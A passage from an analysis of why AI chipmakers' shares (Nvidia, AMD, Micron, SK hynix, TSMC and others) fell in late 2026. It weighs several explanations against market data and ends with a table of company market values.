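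Nvidia and AMD fell mainly because investors paid a lower multiple of expected profit. Nvidia raised its growth forecast in November, and AMD forecast a record fourth quarter. If analysts still expected the same $336 billion of profit as in September, Nvidia's multiple had fallen from 16.3 to about 11 by the end of November. Intel differed in that its October forecast also gave analysts a reason to expect less profit.

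### What caused the fall?

News reports gave at least five reasons: the crisis in Nvidia's leadership, the risk of losing sales in China, doubts about AI spending, high interest rates, and investors selling chip shares to buy Anthropic's. All five had some connection to the timing of the falls. This table lists the largest moves of the index and what had just happened:

| Date | Index | News at the time |
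|---|---|---|
| 5 November | −12.3% | AMD had reported record revenue two days earlier |
| 20 November | −10.7% | The day before, Anthropic began trading and the US extended its chip export rules to rented computing power |
| 24 November | −7.9% | The day before, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive |
| 1 December | +4.7% | Huang's interview with House members brought no new bad news |
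| 4 December | −6.4% | A report said OpenAI's revenue was below its target |

Shares that fall after bad news may have fallen for another reason. The news is more likely to be the cause if the shares recover when the problem goes away, or if the shares of companies without the problem don't fall.

**Nvidia's leadership** passes the first of these tests. Nvidia's shares rose by about a third on the day Huang returned, and it is hard to think of another explanation. But they had already fallen from about $205 to $186.64 in the week before the board announced its inquiry, which was about a third of November's loss. Marvell, which kept its chief executive, fell slightly further than Nvidia over the month. The affair therefore explains much of the movement in Nvidia's shares but little of the fall in the rest of the sector. On the day after Huang's return, Micron fell 11.0%, AMD 8.9% and Nvidia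 5.9%, according to *코스피 장 초반 4% 급락 '4700선'⋯하루 만에 반등 꺾였다* (윤, 2026).

**China risk** is a less well-supported explanation for the fall. The new export rule and Hunterbrook's report on AMD's business in China both came out on 19 November, the day before one of the worst falls. The report probably hurt AMD. But Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion*, counted five falls of 7% or more in AMD's shares within 15 trading days, so a fall of that size in November needed no special cause. SK hynix's shares had already fallen by about a third two weeks before the rule appeared.

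**Interest rates** affect share prices because investors value distant profits less when they can earn more elsewhere. If investors want a return of 10% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $38.60 today. If they want 11%, it is worth $35.20, or 9% less. The same change cuts the value of $100 due next year by less than 1%. Higher rates should therefore have hurt AMD more than Nvidia or SK hynix, because more of AMD's expected profit was years away. But AMD lost less than either between September and early December.

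The daily moves in yields and chip shares don't fit this explanation either. On 1 December chip shares jumped even though the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose to 5.053%, its highest since 18 November (정, 2026, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 강세에 3일째 상승⋯나스닥 1.31% ↑*). On 4 December weak job figures pushed the yield down, but chip shares fell. High rates may still have held the shares down over a longer period, partly by raising AI companies' borrowing costs.

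**Anthropic's share sale** may have drawn some money out of chipmakers. Small investors were selling AMD to buy Anthropic on 19 November. On 4 December Anthropic's shares rose more than 4% to a record while chip shares fell, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (梁露月, 2026). But on 24 November Anthropic's shares fell 6.5%, to below their offering price, and chipmakers fell too. The chip index had also lost 15% in October, before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly. Some funds could have sold chip shares before the offering to raise cash, but that would be hard to prove.

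**Doubts about AI spending** fit the most evidence. They could affect GPU designers, memory companies and TSMC at the same time, and in early October investors had begun to worry about OpenAI's revenue. *코스피, 6% 급락 '4600선' 후퇴⋯하루 만에 급등분 반납* (윤, 2026) reported that BNP Paribas downgraded Micron because delays in building data centres could let memory supply catch up with demand sooner and bring prices down. That would explain why memory companies' shares fell so far despite record profits.

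Current orders were still strong, so investors' doubts were about future ones. South Korea's exports passed $121.6 billion in November, double the total a year earlier, and chips drove the increase (Lee, 2026, *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*). The four largest cloud companies had also raised their spending plans for the year. Exports mostly reflect orders that customers placed months before, so they can't show whether investors were right to worry about 2027 and 2028.

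Broadcom doesn't fit this explanation well. It expects most of its growth to come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two customers whose ability to pay worried investors most, but its shares hardly moved in November. Anthropic's share sale may have reassured Broadcom's shareholders, because it gave Broadcom's largest expected customer more money. Broadcom's shares had also fallen 13% after its September results, so their price may already have reflected some of the bad news.

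### The rebound of 1 December and the fall three days later

Chip shares had one of their best starts to December in nearly 30 years. *英伟达博通领涨 芯片股近30年最佳12月开局* (中财网, 2026) covers 62 companies, which together gained more than $550 billion in market value on 1 December. Nvidia gained about $100 billion of that and Broadcom over $85 billion. AMD's shares rose 8.4% after it announced a partnership with the driverless-car company Waymo. Chip shares ended the month lower than on the first day after four of the six previous best starts, but six cases are too few to support a prediction.

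trend's *US-Börsen* (2026) gave two reasons for the rally: reassuring statements from Huang's interview in Congress, and a report that OpenAI had ambitious plans for revenue and investment. 정 added a report by the news site Semafor that President Trump had talked privately about the US government taking a stake in Nvidia.

The index closed at 10,002 on 3 December and fell to 9,362 the next day. Investors sold chip shares because The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. Three days before the sell-off, they had bought chip shares because of OpenAI's plans.

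There is fairly good evidence that this report caused much of the fall. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% in Tokyo that day before ending down 7%, according to Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, fell 12% in New York. Stocks outside technology did much better, and at that point more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen.

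Nvidia also missed the deadline for filing its quarterly report and disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls. According to 梁露月, Nvidia said its senior management had not set the right tone or reported relationships as company policy required. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) reported that Nvidia fell 7.8%, AMD 8.0% and Broadcom 7.8%. Since AMD and Broadcom fell just as far without a late report, the weakness in Nvidia's controls probably added little to its fall that day.

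### Market values in early December

| Company | Value on 21 September | Value in early December | Price used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5.48 trillion | $3.8 trillion | About $157, 1 December |
| TSMC | About $2.1 trillion, 5 October | About $1.8 trillion | NT$2,260, 4 December |
| Broadcom | $1.73 trillion | $1.6–1.7 trillion | $341.86, 1 December |
| Samsung Electronics | $1.1–1.2 trillion | About $0.8 trillion | 188,000 won, 4 December |
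| Micron | $1.18 trillion | Perhaps $0.8 trillion | Estimate |
| AMD | $1.00 trillion | $0.76 trillion | $463.70, 1 December |
| SK hynix | $0.99 trillion | $0.69 trillion | 1,253,000 won, 4 December |
| Intel | $0.64 trillion | About $0.3 trillion | About $58, 4 December |

The Korean prices are closing prices from 윤's *'전강후약' 코스피, 5% 급락해 5200선 후퇴⋯외인 1조 '팔자'* (2026), converted at 1,327 won to the dollar, the rate in The Korea Times' *Seoul stocks open higher after US chip shares rally* (2026). TSMC's price is its close on 3 December, from 卡優新聞網's *今日台股》台積電開低走高！終場上漲5元* (2026), minus the NT$55 it fell the next day, from 三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電跌55元！台股開高殺低狂瀉1079點*. It is converted at about NT$32 to the dollar, the rate implied by TSMC's third-quarter results. TSMC's shares are more expensive in New York, where they valued the company at $2.5 trillion on 5 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *台积电再创新高 总市值达2.5万亿美元*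 (2026), about a fifth more than in Taipei.

The figure for Micron assumes that it fell by about as much as Samsung and SK hynix, the other two memory companies. Broadcom's share count is an estimate based on the value it gained on 1 December.

The values for Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD are from before the fall on 4 December. If their shares moved with the index that week, each company was worth about 7% less by Friday's close, or about $3.5 trillion for Nvidia and about $0.71 trillion for AMD. Nvidia, TSMC and Broadcom would still be the only three of these companies clearly worth more than $1 trillion.
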